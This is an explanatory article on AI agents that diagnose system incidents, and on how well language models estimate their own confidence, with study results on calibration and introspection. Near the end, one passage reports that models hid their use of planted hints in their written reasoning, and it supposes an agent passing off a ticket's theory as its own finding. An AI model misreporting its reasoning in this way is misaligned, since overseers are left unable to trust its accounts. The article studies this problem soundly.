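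The number of new prompts from users could probably help distinguish a surge of customers from a lost cache. A surge would raise it, while a lost cache would leave it about the same and increase only the reprocessing. The total number of requests can't distinguish them because it rises in both cases.

Without being prompted, Claude can also find the observation that tells possible causes apart. On New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked it about a rise in server errors. Claude traced them to a bug in the code that processes images, then checked who was triggering it. About 200 accounts were sending requests with exactly 22 images each, and they belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts that someone had created in the same way. Claude concluded it was fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed an ordinary bug report without calling in the team that handles account abuse.

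Palcuie rates Claude as superhuman at gathering evidence but doesn't trust it to respond to incidents alone. This is one engineer's experience, but it carries some weight because he is criticising his employer's product. He gave the talk in March 2026, and newer models may make the mistake less often. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a more favourable case, in which Claude investigated why about 44 automated tests weren't running and found that they had disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning. Timing gave Claude a useful lead there, although timing alone had misled it in the cache incidents.

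### A familiar attack that wasn't one

Skilled people can make the same mistakes. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic for many websites, began returning errors to their visitors. The company's engineers first suspected a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

Cloudflare's team had good reasons to suspect an attack. There had recently been a series of very large attacks, and the errors came and went, which was unusual for an internal fault. Then Cloudflare's status page failed too, although it ran on separate infrastructure, and some of the team thought an attacker might be targeting both. In Bayesian terms, the recent attacks justified a high prior for an attack, and the status page's failure was far more likely under an attack than under an internal fault, but it turned out to be a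 coincidence.

The outage began with a change to a database's permissions at 11:05 UTC, which caused a query to return duplicate rows. Cloudflare used the query's output in a file that helps it recognise automated traffic. The duplicates pushed the file past a limit of 200 entries, and the software that routes traffic failed when it read the file. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes. Each one was good or bad depending on which part of the database ran the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again.

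Comparing the timing of the errors with this five-minute schedule might have shown which of the two explanations was right, since an outside attacker would have no reason to follow it. But someone would first have had to think of the file as a possible cause.

From 11:32 to 13:05 the engineers also investigated Workers KV, a storage service whose poor responses seemed to be causing trouble elsewhere, and tried to restore it with measures such as limiting accounts. But Workers KV was failing because it depended on the broken routing software. By 13:37 the team was confident that the file had caused the outage, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing again. The published timeline doesn't show when they gave up the attack theory, so it's unclear how much of the delay the theory caused. An agent that searched Cloudflare's incident records would have found the same recent attacks and could easily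 have suspected an attack too.

### Checking a suspicion separately

Fairly simple checks can reduce some of these errors. Lu and colleagues turned their list of failures into instructions and tools. The agent gets an overview of the available data before its first query, audits its approach, and must reconcile its draft answer with the evidence before finishing. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points across all 14 combinations of agent, model and data set they tested. In the one combination they ran five times, it rose from 43.5% to 52.5%. But the agents misinterpreted telemetry about as often as before, so the checks appear to help more with collecting evidence than with interpreting it.

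These checks don't remove a false lead in the incident report itself. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem for the software of Volvo's driverless mining trucks in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*. In their early experiments, single agents tended to latch onto causes suggested by the person reporting the fault. Their system therefore removes the suspected cause from the report and has one agent, in a separate session, look for evidence both for and against it. Other agents investigate using only the observed symptoms. The system then merges and ranks all the proposed causes.

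In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp and in some repeat runs drove onto it. The reporter had noticed the truck briefly exceeding its speed limit and blamed the speed control. The defect was in a different component, which stopped searching for dangerous ground whenever the truck went above a certain speed. A single agent with the same model and tools as the divided system followed the reporter's theory in all three of its answers. In the divided system, an agent that had not seen the theory found the defect, but only because the rewritten report still mentioned the excess speed. Whoever removes a reporter's explanation therefore has to keep the observation behind it.

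Discarding the reporter's theory altogether would also have been a mistake. In another incident, only the agent assigned to check the reporter's theory produced a cause that both human experts rated fully correct.

Across 12 incidents, the divided system included the faulty file in its top three answers 10 times and the single agent 8 times. That difference could be chance, and the systems differed in more than how they handled the reporter's theory. The divided system cost a median of $8.69 per incident, against $0.94 for the single agent. Its ranking also favoured causes that several agents had found, so the correct answer in the ramp incident dropped to third place because only one agent had found it. Agreement is weaker evidence when the agents share a model and a summary of the data, since they may all miss the same thing.

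## Asking the model whether it knows

Some wrong diagnoses get past even careful checks, so an on-call engineer needs to know which ones to doubt. Unlike a novelty score, which measures how unfamiliar the incident is, a confidence score estimates how likely the diagnosis is to be correct. Engineers can get a confidence score from a language model in four ways.

| Source of confidence | Access it needs | Cost | How it fails |
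|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each word, which many commercial models don't expose | Almost none | Mixes doubt about the cause with doubt about the wording |
| A stated percentage | Any model | A line of extra output | Usually too high |
| Agreement across repeated answers | Any model | Several runs instead of one | Misses errors that the model repeats |
| Probes of internal activations | The model's internals, plus labelled answers | Training once, then almost none | Gets worse on cases unlike its training data |

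### How the four methods work

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. High probabilities throughout an answer mean that the model had few competing ways to continue. But *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) points out that these probabilities mix uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing. Suppose a model would write "full disk" 40% of the time, "disk full" 35% and "no space left on the disk" 20%. No phrase has a probability above 40%, although the model would give an answer with the same meaning 95% of the time.

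*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced a variant called P(True) that avoids this problem. The model answers, then receives its own answer with the options "True" and "False". The probability it gives to "True" is its confidence.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage is simpler. But the model generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer, so it need not match how often the model is right.

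The third method asks the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ. Its best-known form is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested on question answering. Software groups answers that have the same meaning, treating two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, the score is

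*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₘ log *p*ₘ)

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. If seven of ten diagnoses blame a DNS fault, two blame port exhaustion and one blames a firewall rule, *H* is 0.80 with natural logarithms. If all ten blame DNS in different words, *H* is 0.

Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers per question. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. The models they tested are now old. Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. In one case, the software treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting answers, and it could do the same with "full disk" and "full disk on server 7".

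Cost is a bigger obstacle for agents. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, so ten answers can require 45 comparisons. An agent would also have to repeat its whole investigation for each answer. A single agent cost $0.94 per incident in the Volvo study, so ten runs would cost about $9. Repeating only the last step is cheaper, but then every answer relies on the same evidence.

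A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and predicts whether the answer is right. *Semantic Entropy Probes* proposes training one to estimate semantic entropy from a single answer instead of repeated runs. Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar classifier and found that it did worse on questions from a different data set than the one it was trained on. An unfamiliar incident creates the same kind of mismatch with the training data.

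Asking a model to state its confidence takes the least computation and may be good enough for ranking answers. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave research tasks to agents built on five models and compared the signals at the end of each run. Stated confidence averaged an AUROC of 0.85 and beat every measure based on token probabilities. On two models, they also computed ten measures of agreement across eight runs of each task. Stated confidence beat all ten on web-search questions but not on a set of expert-level exam questions.

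### Why repeated answers can agree on the same error

Repeating a question reveals uncertainty only if the model's probabilities are spread over several answers. If an error message leads a model to assign 99% probability to "DNS fault", ten independent answers will all be "DNS fault" about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), whether or not DNS is at fault. Agreement therefore reflects how much probability the model assigns to an answer, and a misleading symptom can make that probability high for a wrong answer.

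*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by testing several detectors on four models and two sets of factual questions. It counted an error as self-consistent if a model's main answer and 15 further samples all made the same mistake. The table gives the range of AUROC.

| Detector | Errors that varied | Errors that repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
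| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy detected repeated errors no better than chance, and sometimes worse. Farquhar and colleagues had warned that their method doesn't help with systematic mistakes. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller models but about as many repeated ones. If that trend has continued, repeated errors make up a growing share of models' mistakes.

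A second model helps because different models tend to make different errors. On questions where one model made a self-consistent error, a larger model from another company made the same error only 9.6% of the time. The benefit may be smaller in an incident. Trivia errors come from what each model learned, but a model can also mistake one failure for a similar one because the log is misleading, and both models would read the same log.

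### From "I know" to "I will succeed"

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave researchers much of their vocabulary for this subject. Their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters and is small by current standards, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the options were labelled with letters. Replacing one option with "none of the above" significantly reduced both accuracy and calibration. Choosing RCACopilot's "Unseen incident" option requires much the same judgement, so a team shouldn't assume that a model well calibrated on known causes will also use that option well.

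They also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before giving one. For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The table shows how well the resulting estimates separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, measured by AUROC.

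| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The model's ability to judge whether it knew an answer carried over only partly to new tasks, and its calibration did worse. After training on trivia alone, the model gave uniformly low estimates for story completion, even for stories it could complete. It was mostly underconfident on word problems, but training on more varied tasks made it overconfident. Unfamiliar material can therefore make a model either underconfident or overconfident.

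P(IK) also changed with the information available. For a question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the estimate was 18% with the question alone and 78% once the prompt included an encyclopedia article with the answer. An agent that finds the right runbook should similarly become more confident. But wrong hints partly misled the model on mathematical problems, so an outdated runbook could well raise confidence too.

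Knowing a fact is a smaller matter than finishing a job. An agent might make 30 queries, misread one and still recover, or get every fact right and choose the wrong repair. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, therefore extended P(IK) to P(IS), the probability that "I succeed":

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model *M* succeeds at task *t*, given information *I*)

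The information might be only the task, the work so far, or a finished solution.

### Forecasts before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues picked 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. The average task requires changing 107 lines in about four files. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted every task, and automated tests checked whether they had succeeded. A second agent built on the same model then forecast success. It could read files and search the code but not run anything.

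The forecaster worked under four conditions. In the first, it saw the task and the code before the work began. In the second, it saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the attempt. In the third, it reviewed the finished change. In the fourth, it also saw the finished change, but its instructions were to look for bugs before forecasting.

The table gives the average forecast, with the AUROC for separating successes from failures in brackets.

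| Model | Actual success | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average forecast was far above the actual success rate, and the forecasts barely separated successes from failures. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts put it below 30%.

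Seeing the finished work seemed to make the forecasts less informative. All three models had a higher AUROC before the work than after it, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In one task, the forecaster first gave the agent a 45% chance of success because it doubted that the agent could find the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a plausible change, it raised its forecast to 82%, but the change failed. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a tidy solution draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. A fluent diagnosis could distract a reviewing agent in the same way.

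The models' forecasts of their own success fell as they worked, most steeply for Claude, from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. These drops did little to distinguish attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. Average forecasts for the two groups stayed within five points of each other throughout, and Claude's fell slightly more on attempts that succeeded. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. An engineer who interrupted Claude whenever its forecast dropped would have stopped successful attempts as well as failing ones.

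Asking the models to look for bugs lowered their forecasts, which brought them closer to the truth, but didn't always help them identify the failures. GPT's forecasts fell about as much on successes (11 points) as on failures (12 points). A correction based on past outcomes, the subject of the next section, would have improved GPT's forecasts more. Claude's forecasts fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, so looking for bugs may have given those two models information about which tasks had failed. But with so few tasks, neither result was statistically significant.

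In one case, an agent had added a missing field to a list in a library catalogue's code. The ordinary reviewer gave the change an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later step would drop the field from the output and put the chance at 25%. The change failed. A bug-hunting review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary one.

Agreement between models was misleading here too. Before starting work, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. When the models looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. This was better, but an engineer still couldn't rely on a prediction just because all three models made it.

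The study used coding tasks rather than incidents. An operations agent can often test a diagnosis directly, for example by counting sockets, while these forecasters couldn't run any tests. Incidents also involve time pressure and incomplete telemetry, so we can't infer from this study whether agents are more or less overconfident about outages. The models date from late 2025, and Gemini's results include only 22 successes.

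### When in a task to ask

Li and colleagues' research agents were poor at predicting their own success until they had finished a run. Halfway through, no signal averaged an AUROC above 0.60, and average stated confidence was 77%, although only 31% of the runs would succeed. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, which was still much too high, but the ranking of runs by likely success had become useful.

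The researchers attribute the late improvement to changes of direction. On one web-search benchmark, the agent abandoned its line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and an average of 8.5 times per run. Confidence in an abandoned line has little to do with the final answer. Agents working at a command line changed direction less often, and their confidence halfway through had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78.

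At the end of these command-line tasks, AUROC was 0.79 to 0.87, far better than in Kaddour and colleagues' coding study. A plausible reason is that the command-line agents had run commands and seen the results, while Kaddour's forecasters could only read. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test. If it is right, an operations agent's confidence should be more reliable after it has checked the suspected cause than when it first names it. An investigation in which the agent mostly reads logs and often changes its theory is probably closer to the research tasks.

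Asking at every step may also make agents less successful. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested five models on simulated shopping, household and web tasks. Average success was 28.6% when the prompt asked for a confidence value at each step, 27.8% when the agent's history also kept the earlier values, and 27.0% when the prompt also asked how ambiguous the request was.

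Matsnev calls this capability dilution and suggests that reporting uncertainty uses up reasoning that the task needs. With roughly 2,500 runs per prompt, such small drops could be due to chance. Success on REAL, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, fell much further, from 32.1% to 19.2%, while success on the household tasks hardly changed. Every prompt asked for at least one confidence value, so the study can't show how asking for one value affects success compared with asking for none. With the extra question, agents became better at noticing when a request lacked necessary details. An operations agent could similarly report whether it doubts its diagnosis or lacks the data to make one.

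GPT-5.1 was overconfident under every prompt and on every benchmark. Its expected calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. This measure groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. An error of 0.24 means that confidence differed from the success rate by 24 percentage points on average.

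Matsnev also found that the length of a run can make such signals look more predictive than they are. The geometric mean of GPT-5.1's confidence values over a whole household task predicted success with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, but random numbers in their place scored 0.92 to 0.94. Failed runs took more steps, and the geometric mean tends to fall as steps are added, so the score mostly reflected length. Lu and colleagues found that agents that diagnose incidents also took more rounds of queries when they were wrong. A team should therefore check that a confidence signal predicts errors better than a simple count of steps.

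### Results from late 2026

Newer models are not uniformly overconfident. The table compares average stated confidence with actual success in three studies.

| Task | Model | Stated | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving open problems in geometry | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% |
| Naming a text's author | Claude Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% |
| Naming a text's author | Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.0% | 16.7% |
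| Naming a text's author | GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| Naming a text's author | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |
| Answering questions as an agent | GPT-5.6-sol | 98.5% | 82.9% |

The first row comes from Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They had the model list 100 unsolved conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of solving, then excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the wording was faulty. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87, although its forecasts implied it would solve about 54. The forecasts were better at ranking the problems than at predicting the total, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70.

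Solving nine open problems is impressive, and the way the problems were selected probably makes the model look more overconfident than it is. A model that chooses problems by its own forecasts will pick many whose difficulty it has underestimated. An operations agent that used its own confidence to choose which incidents to repair would create the same bias.

The author-naming results come from *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 was right more often than it predicted, and it named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of its answers, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek. Models may have learned that identifying an author from one text is hard, whereas a look-alike failure seems easy to identify.

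*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the source of the last row, shows a different problem. GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, so an engineer could hardly use its confidence to choose which ones to check. Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. Its answers at 90% or above were right 94.8% of the time, and those between 80% and 89% were right 65% of the time. When the researchers buried the evidence, as it routinely is in real telemetry, accuracy in the top group fell to 88.9%, while its average confidence fell only from 94.5% to 93.5%.

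*Blind Spots* (2026) comes closest to operations work because it asked models to forecast their success at command-line tasks. All of them were overconfident before starting. The gap was smallest for GLM-5.2, at 13 to 15 points, and largest for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, at 38 to 41 points. On the harder of two benchmarks, the models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell. None of these studies used incidents, and models differ too much for a team to apply any study's figures to its own model.

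### Why self-knowledge is hard to train

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that guessing is then always the better strategy. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits doubt, so developers who tune models to do well on such tests encourage guessing.

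Penalizing wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *c* / (1 + *c*). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. This scoring is closer to the situation in an outage, where a wrong repair can be much worse than none.

Human feedback can add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer fluent, confident answers, so training on their ratings rewards the model for sounding confident even when it is unsure.

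Suitable training labels are also scarce. A trainer can mark an answer wrong, but whether the answer is known differs from model to model, so Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question from the model itself. Those labels go out of date as further training changes what the model knows. For incidents, each sampled answer would be a full investigation, and nobody can label failures that haven't been seen yet.

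Some facts, such as people's birthdays, don't follow from any pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has only been pretrained to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. The port limit on one company's mail servers is a similar fact. It may appear in the training data once or never, and a model can still produce a plausible number.

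In operations, what a model can know also depends on the live system. A model may be able to answer "Why is outgoing mail stuck?" while the socket counts are available, but not after someone restarts the machine. It therefore can't tell from the question alone whether it will know the answer. It has to base its confidence on the evidence it has gathered and on whether that evidence is still current.

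Training on outcomes can help somewhat. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent for stating confidence that matched its eventual success. The main reward was

reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent with a 70% chance of success earns 0.79 on average by stating 70% and only 0.70 by stating 100%, so the most accurate forecast is also the most rewarding one.

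On household tasks in a text game, the agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that drop came from the agent learning that it usually failed. The success rate measured over individual steps was 5.7%, and average confidence dropped from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always stated the average success rate would have almost no calibration error, but its confidence would be useless for choosing which answers to check.

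The trained agent became better at recognising, from the first step, which tasks it would fail. It did not reliably improve at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although there were early signs of improvement in a second game. An operations agent trained this way might learn that storage incidents are hard without learning to tell whether its current diagnosis is right. The model had only 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may learn more.

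### Whether models can introspect

A model could estimate its confidence by detecting something about its own internal state, or by judging how hard the question looks, as any outside observer could. Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can feel directly and others must infer from behaviour. The difference matters for look-alike failures because they look easy from outside.

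Several experiments suggest that models have some privileged access to their own behaviour and knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Binder and colleagues, who trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's. The first model's predictions were more accurate, even though the second had learned from records of the first model's behaviour. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found weaker evidence of this in two models with different training data, each of which was somewhat better at predicting what it knew itself.

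Other researchers insert a pattern into a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets strict criteria for such tests. For example, a report must be accurate, and the model must have registered its state internally before putting it into words. The paper also acknowledges that models' accounts of themselves are often wrong and that some are made up. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text the same while changing the activations, and found that the changes influenced what the model reported.

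The main objection is that models can pass these tests without introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined tests in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. Classifiers that saw only the input did equally well, so the models needn't have consulted their internal states. In tests that insert patterns into a model's activations, models couldn't reliably tell this tampering from manipulation of the input. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is odd. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replies that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection.

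Other evidence is just as divided. *Agentic Large Language Models* also cites Song and colleagues, who found that a model's judgements about grammar matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) mentions the possibility that a model may suppress a signal about its own state that researchers can still recover from its token probabilities. This would complicate such results. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate answers alone rarely establish whether a model is introspecting, and that researchers need to trace the mechanism behind them.

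Models' explanations of their reasoning deserve similar caution. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in prompts. The models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning less than half the time. An agent might likewise adopt the theory in an incident ticket and present it as the result of its own investigation.

A confidence score that ranks diagnoses well on a team's own incidents is useful for familiar failures, whether or not it comes from introspection. But even perfect introspection can't distinguish between failures that look alike, such as an attack and a full disk, if the agent has read only the evidence they share, because its internal state and therefore its confidence will be the same in both cases.

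## Checking confidence against past incidents

Practitioners at Westermo found an agent's confidence value hard to interpret because nobody had compared it with how often the agent was right. A team can make that comparison using past incidents whose causes it has confirmed. The team can then correct values that are consistently too high or too low, but the correction is reliable only while new incidents resemble the past ones.

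### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE), the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy. Once the team has sorted past diagnoses into bins by stated confidence, the formula is

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracy in bin *m* − average confidence in bin *m*|

Here *n* is the number of diagnoses and *n*ₘ the number in bin *m*. The table shows 100 invented diagnoses.

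| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 9 | 45% | 0.15 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 18 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 95% | 35 | 70% | 0.25 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.215, so confidence was off by 21.5 percentage points on average, and always too high.

The result depends on how diagnoses are grouped into bins. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns that ECE with fixed bins can be substantially biased. One reason is that small bins can show large gaps by chance. If an agent is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence, a bin of ten such diagnoses will still show a gap of 20 points or more nearly a quarter of the time.

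ECE also doesn't measure how well confidence separates right diagnoses from wrong ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares two agents that review code. Agent A always states 70% confidence, while agent B states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If both are right 70% of the time, A has an ECE of 0 and B has an ECE of 0.125, even though B's confidence distinguishes every error from every right answer. The Brier score takes this separation into account. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and A scores 0.21 while B scores 0.03. A team should therefore report the Brier score or AUROC alongside ECE.

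### Platt scaling and binning

Binning can also correct confidence. The team replaces each stated value with the accuracy of its bin, so in the table 95% becomes 70%. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve instead:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

Here *s* is the stated confidence, and software chooses *a* and *b* to fit past outcomes. For the table, *a* = 3 and *b* = −2 turn 60%, 80% and 95% into 45%, 60% and 70%, the same values binning gives. Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it can work with fewer incidents than binning, which needs enough in every bin. But it assumes the correction follows this curve, while binning can follow any shape. Two common related methods are isotonic regression, which fits steps that never go down, and temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's logits by a single number.

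These methods correct the scale of a score but can't add information to it. Platt scaling with a positive *a* leaves the diagnoses in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. If an agent states 95% for every diagnosis and is right 62% of the time, either method will change every 95% to 62%. The new scores are better calibrated, but an engineer still can't tell which diagnoses to check.

In *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures*, Henry, Pradhan and Popovic (2026) at Cisco had Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnose Wi-Fi failures from recordings of network traffic. The model stated a confidence of exactly 95% in 71% of cases, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.57 for finding the diagnoses that needed review. The researchers also built a score that ignored the model's own estimate and combined the validity of its evidence with agreement between runs and between two models. This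 score varied widely, from 0.075 to 0.625, but its AUROC was only 0.55 when the system chose answers by majority vote. The runs often agreed that there was no fault when there was one.

A test of an AI research assistant shows the same limit. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) reports that isotonic regression cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.325 to 0.164 but barely changed a measure of how well confidence filtered out errors, which went from 0.079 to 0.076.

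### PACE-LM

*PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Illinois, was the first detailed attempt to calibrate a language model's diagnoses of incidents. It treats the diagnosing model as a black box, so the method needs only the incident's description and the proposed cause. A conference version, *LM-PACE*, followed in 2024.

The method first searches the archive for similar incidents with known causes, about 15 on average. GPT-4 then produces two scores.

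For the first score, GPT-4 judges whether those past incidents give enough evidence to assess the new one. It writes several analyses and answers yes or no after each, and the score is the share of yes answers. For the second score, GPT-4 compares the proposed cause with the past incidents and rates how truthful, well supported and informative it is. It does this several times, and the score is the average rating. A mapping then turns the two scores into one confidence value. The researchers fitted it on 2,000 incidents, choosing the settings with the lowest ECE, and tested it on 3,000 others.

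GPT-4 diagnosed 43.4% of incidents correctly, compared with 22% to 31% for the older models. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) with and without each part of the method.

| Diagnosing model | Both scores, fitted mapping | Second score only, fitted mapping | Both scores, no fitted mapping | Second score only, no fitted mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.082 | 0.157 | 0.118 | 0.261 |
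| GPT-3.5 Turbo, shown three past incidents | 0.084 | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.327 |
| Text-DaVinci-003, shown three past incidents | 0.081 | 0.219 | 0.132 | 0.459 |

Adding the question about evidence to the raw rating cut GPT-4's error from 0.261 to 0.118, while fitting a mapping to the rating alone cut it only to 0.157. When the evidence score was low, GPT-4 tended to rate wrong causes too high and right ones too low. The evidence score therefore partly serves as a novelty detector, since a low score indicates that the archive holds little to compare the incident with.

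People also checked the GPT-4 diagnoses that received 80% to 100% confidence. They judged 86% of them clearly similar or very similar to the true cause, which is within that range.

These results are good for 2023, but they have several limits. Human labels were too expensive for the whole data set, so GPT-4 labeled the diagnoses as correct or incorrect by comparing them with the recorded causes. The researchers tuned its cutoff to match human labels on a separate set. Still, GPT-4 produced the diagnoses, the confidence scores and the labels, so one blind spot could affect all three. Tran and colleagues found a likely blind spot when they tested automatic scoring on cloud incidents. A model attributed failed file uploads to a generic "backend service, API, or database" issue when the cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, but it still received high scores because it had described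 the symptoms correctly. If GPT-4's labels contained many errors of this kind, confidence in vague diagnoses would look more justified than it was.

The human check covered only the top range, so it can't show whether low confidence was justified. ECE is also a weak test here, because an estimator that stated 43.4% for every diagnosis by GPT-4 would have an ECE of about zero, lower than the reported 0.082. The human check suggests that PACE-LM was better than such an estimator at finding good diagnoses, but the study gives no AUROC to show how much better. The study also doesn't report ECE separately for new kinds of failure or mention splitting the incidents by date.

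### Methods since PACE-LM

The most promising later method, XCONF, also consults a record, but this one contains the model's own successes and failures (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, *Confidence Comes from Experience*, 2026). When an agent finishes a task, XCONF finds the 50 past attempts closest to it in both subject and stated confidence, and calculates their success rate. The model then reads those attempts, names any mistake it keeps making, and restates its confidence. The final value is the average of the success rate and the restated confidence.

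Platt scaling gives the same value to any two diagnoses for which the agent stated 90% confidence. XCONF can give them different values if one concerns disks, where the agent has usually been right, and the other concerns certificates, where it has often been wrong. On AppWorld, a benchmark where failed attempts tend to look successful, XCONF's AUROC averaged 0.86 across four models, against 0.72 for stated confidence. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, ECE fell from 0.164 to 0.087.

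The method still works with some errors in the recorded outcomes, provided the outcomes come from an independent source. Labels from a separate model that agreed with the true outcomes 91% of the time preserved most of the benefit. When the model graded its own attempts, the record was worse than one with no outcomes, because the model mislabeled the confident errors that the method is meant to catch. PACE-LM's labels are less of a concern because GPT-4 could see the recorded cause. Using another model's record usually lowered AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06, so an old record will probably be somewhat less useful after a team upgrades its agent.

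If XCONF's record holds nothing similar to an incident, its estimate drifts toward the model's usual success rate at that level of confidence. That rate is a sensible guess for an average task but probably far too high for a new failure.

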